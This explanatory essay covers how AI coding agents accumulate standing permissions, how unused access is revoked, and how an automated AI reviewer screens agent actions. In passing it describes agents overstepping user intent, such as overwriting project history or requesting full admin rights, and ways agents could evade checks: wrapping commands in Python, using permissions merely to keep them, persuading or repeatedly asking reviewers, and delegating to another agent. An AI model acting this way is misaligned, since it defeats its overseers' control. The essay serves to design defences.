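Users also let agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share exceeds 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same Anthropic study. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that some of this rise may come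 from users changing the settings to suit their preferences, since the product originally asked them to approve every action.

Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Users seem to be replacing advance approval with supervision during the work. An interruption can stop a mistake in progress, but the agent keeps its permissions for the next session.

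### From one approval to a standing rule

A user who tires of prompts can tell Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that always allows certain commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write the program itself. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.

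These rules are standing privileges and some of the most direct evidence for the ratchet described at the start. A user permits a whole class of actions to dismiss one prompt, and the rule stays after the task ends. The figures don't show how many rules were still useful or how often users deleted them, but permission to run any program is broader than almost any single task requires.

Claude Code's automated check ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on, because otherwise an agent could avoid the check by wrapping a dangerous command in a Python program. But the rules stay in the settings file, so the excess permissions return as soon as the user switches to another mode.

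### Removing access that nobody uses

Software can also withdraw permissions that their holders haven't used for a set period. Netflix released an early tool of this kind, Repokid, in 2017. It checked Amazon's records of which cloud services Netflix's applications had used, and removed their permissions for the rest. Amazon and Google now offer their cloud customers tools that find unused permissions, though the customer usually decides whether to remove them. Since 2020, Android phones have withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as location access, from apps the user hasn't opened for several months.

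Rules that remove unused access seem to have plenty to remove. Veza (2025) reports that 38% of all accounts in its data were dormant and that inactive users held 16.5% of permissions. Entrosecurity's *144:1 Non-Human to Human Identities* reports that more than 60% of non-human identities are idle but still hold privileged access. At Segment, 60% of privileged access had gone unused for 30 days. The companies behind the two larger data sets sell clean-up tools, and an idle account may still be needed. These figures suggest how much access such rules could reach, but not how much they have removed or how often they broke something.

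In the earlier example, 10,000 entitlements become excess each month. Suppose 80% of them go unused from then on, and software removes anything unused for 90 days. About 24,000 of those entitlements are waiting for removal at any time, compared with about 1,900 under a seven-day limit. A short limit suits agents better than people, because an agent that hasn't used a permission for a week is probably not in the middle of a task that needs it, whereas an employee may be on holiday.

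The other 2,000 a month stay in use although nobody needs them, so they go to the reviewers. The reviewers can remove only slightly more than that, 2,200 a month, so the total would level off only once more than 90% of their list was excess. In this example, removing unused access greatly reduces the reviewers' work but leaves them with the cases that are hardest to recognise.

### Permissions that people need once a year

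If Maria needs a permission every December to close the accounts, a rule that removes permissions after 90 days without use will remove it by the end of March every year. Its usage record looks the same as that of a permission she will never need again. Emergency permissions are harder still to judge by use, since a firm hopes never to use them.

If a phone removes a permission by mistake, the user can easily restore it by opening the app and tapping to allow the request. When a firm's year-end program loses access and fails at night, the person who can restore it may be asleep, and the program may already have done half its work. Staff can also misjudge which credentials are in use, as Cloudflare's did when they missed four that they wrongly believed were unused. Software that checks usage records would avoid that mistake, provided every system keeps them.

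A firm can reduce the harm by removing the permission but leaving Maria eligible to request it again. She then loses a few minutes in December instead of a day. The owner of a scheduled program could record how often it runs, so that the rule waits 13 months before removing a yearly job's permission. Emergency permissions need an exemption from the rule and a person to check them, which is manageable if there are only a few.

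### Agents that keep their access active

Frequent use can hide excess access, as with the program that opened the customer database every night to produce output nobody read. An agent might begin every task by searching all 40 databases it can reach, in case one contains something relevant. Even if it only ever uses results from three, the records will show daily use of all 40, so a rule that revokes unused access won't remove any of them.

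People are less likely to open 40 databases because it is tedious. An agent can do it in seconds, and a developer may have told it to gather as much context as possible. A rule that revokes unused access therefore works best on abandoned accounts and worst on busy agents with broad access, which may be more dangerous.

A better record would link each use of a permission to the task that prompted it and to what the agent did next. The firm could then treat a permission as unused if the agent had opened a database but never relied on the contents. This is hard to judge reliably, because an agent may read something and correctly decide to ignore it. An easier rule is to count only uses that belong to a task a person has requested and not yet closed. That would catch an agent that keeps going after its task has closed, but not one that searches too widely during a legitimate task.

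### Using an AI system as the reviewer

An AI reviewer has no practical limit on the number of decisions it can make, so the main concern is how often it is wrong. Anthropic uses one to check every action of its internal agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August, the reviewer made a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. People taking eight seconds per decision would have needed more than two million hours to do the same work.

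Anthropic says the check in Claude Code skips file reads and edits within the project, since they are low-risk or easy to reverse. For other actions, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the model evaluates it again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

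| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick judgement, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Careful reasoning removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. The full check would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually finds another way to do the work. If the same system wrongly removed a permission, the agent might have no alternative until someone restored it.

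In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the model took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. It also treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. An AI system that reviews old permissions could easily make the same mistake, because somebody approved nearly all of them at some point.

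The check has also caught excessive grants. An Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The check detected the mismatch and blocked the assignment. That comparison was fairly easy because the request was recent and specific. Deciding whether a permission from last year is still needed requires knowledge of current work, and Anthropic's tests don't cover such decisions.

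### Which decisions should people keep?

Some security specialists argue that firms must remove access as fast as agents acquire it. Ganesh Mallaya of AppViewX told SC Media that quarterly review "just stops working" when identities appear faster than teams can meet to discuss them. Marshall Heilman of DTEX wants systems to contain threats before a person could intervene. Palo Alto Networks gives this view some support, reporting that the fastest intrusions now lead to data theft in 72 minutes. It also found that 91% of respondents believed they could quickly contain a compromised agent, but fewer than half of organisations had controls such as credential revocation for their agents.

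Others want to reserve human review for decisions with serious consequences. Kevin Surace of TokenCore told SC Media that a verified person should approve an action only when it has real business consequences, and that firms should automate routine work such as expiry and removing unused identities. All these executives represent companies with products to sell. But Anthropic, which has an interest in promoting its automated check, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Surapani and colleagues likewise argue that people must be able to intervene while an agent is working and contest the result afterwards.

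The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because removing access and granting it carry different risks. Someone can usually restore a permission that software wrongly removes, after a delay, but an agent that is wrongly granted one may publish customer data before anyone notices. A firm could therefore let software remove access freely and grant narrow, reversible permissions, while people decide on broad or irreversible ones. Some removals also deserve a person's attention, such as cutting off a program that runs hospital equipment.

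At this scale, people rely mostly on software to select the cases they review. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people. Even at half an hour each, those 50 take only 25 hours, so reviewers can be thorough, but they will never see a dangerous case that the software ranks too low.

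A firm can estimate how often this happens by also having its reviewers check a random sample of the cases the software passed. If 1% of those cases contained a problem, a sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of the problem cases. Detecting rarer problems would require a much larger sample.

Fast decisions about single actions also leave an agent's combined permissions unchecked. An automated reviewer might correctly approve 100 small permissions without noticing what they allow together. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. A person who approves a limit on each agent's total permissions once a month would make far fewer decisions than one who answers every prompt, and could consider the permissions in combination.

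Human review may remain slow even when people concentrate on the most consequential decisions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Managers who face the same pressure when reviewing permissions may be tempted to count fewer decisions as consequential until the queue disappears.

### When an agent argues for keeping its access

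Access accumulates partly because nobody complains about having too much. When access expires by default, an agent that can request a renewal may object each time a permission is about to expire. It can write a thousand detailed explanations of how the permission might help with future work, with little effort. The agent may simply be trying to finish its tasks, since more access is often useful.

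The reviewer then has to weigh a specific benefit against a vague risk. If persuasive requests raise the renewal rate for unneeded 30-day grants from 50% to 95%, the average survival under the earlier formula rises from 45 days to 585. The effect would be the same even if most of the requests were honest, because an agent doesn't necessarily need a permission that might be useful.

Anthropic dealt with a similar problem by showing its automated reviewer the user's messages and the actions the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the reviewer that the user had already agreed. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions when it was shown everything.

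The same approach could work for renewals, though Anthropic hasn't tested it there. The reviewer would see who requested the work, whether the task is still open and when the agent last needed the permission. The reviewer would sometimes miss a good reason, such as an unusual dependency that only the agent has found. The agent could instead point to a task or document that the reviewer can check independently, but this works only if the agent can't create or reopen the task itself.

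An agent can still influence the decision through its behaviour when the explanation is hidden. If the reviewer looks at recent use, an agent can keep a permission by using it, even if nobody intended that effect. Earlier renewals can also look like evidence of need, as earlier approvals did in Anthropic's misses. A reviewer would do better to start from the person's original request and ask whether the agent would receive this permission today.

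An agent can also get a favourable answer by asking repeatedly. If a reviewer approves 17% of overreaching requests and judges each attempt independently, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance of at least one approval. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same reviewer will often reach the same answer, but rewording a request may change it. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A renewal system could likewise send the case to a person after one refusal, with that refusal attached.

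The agent must also not be able to change the rules for renewing its access. Claude Code's default rules block an agent from editing its own permission settings, and from installing keys or scheduled jobs that would outlast the session. An agent with the right to manage other accounts could get around a similar block by giving the permission to a second agent and asking it to do the work. The right to manage accounts is therefore one of the few that a person should decide whether to renew, preferably someone who doesn't depend on the agent to meet a deadline.
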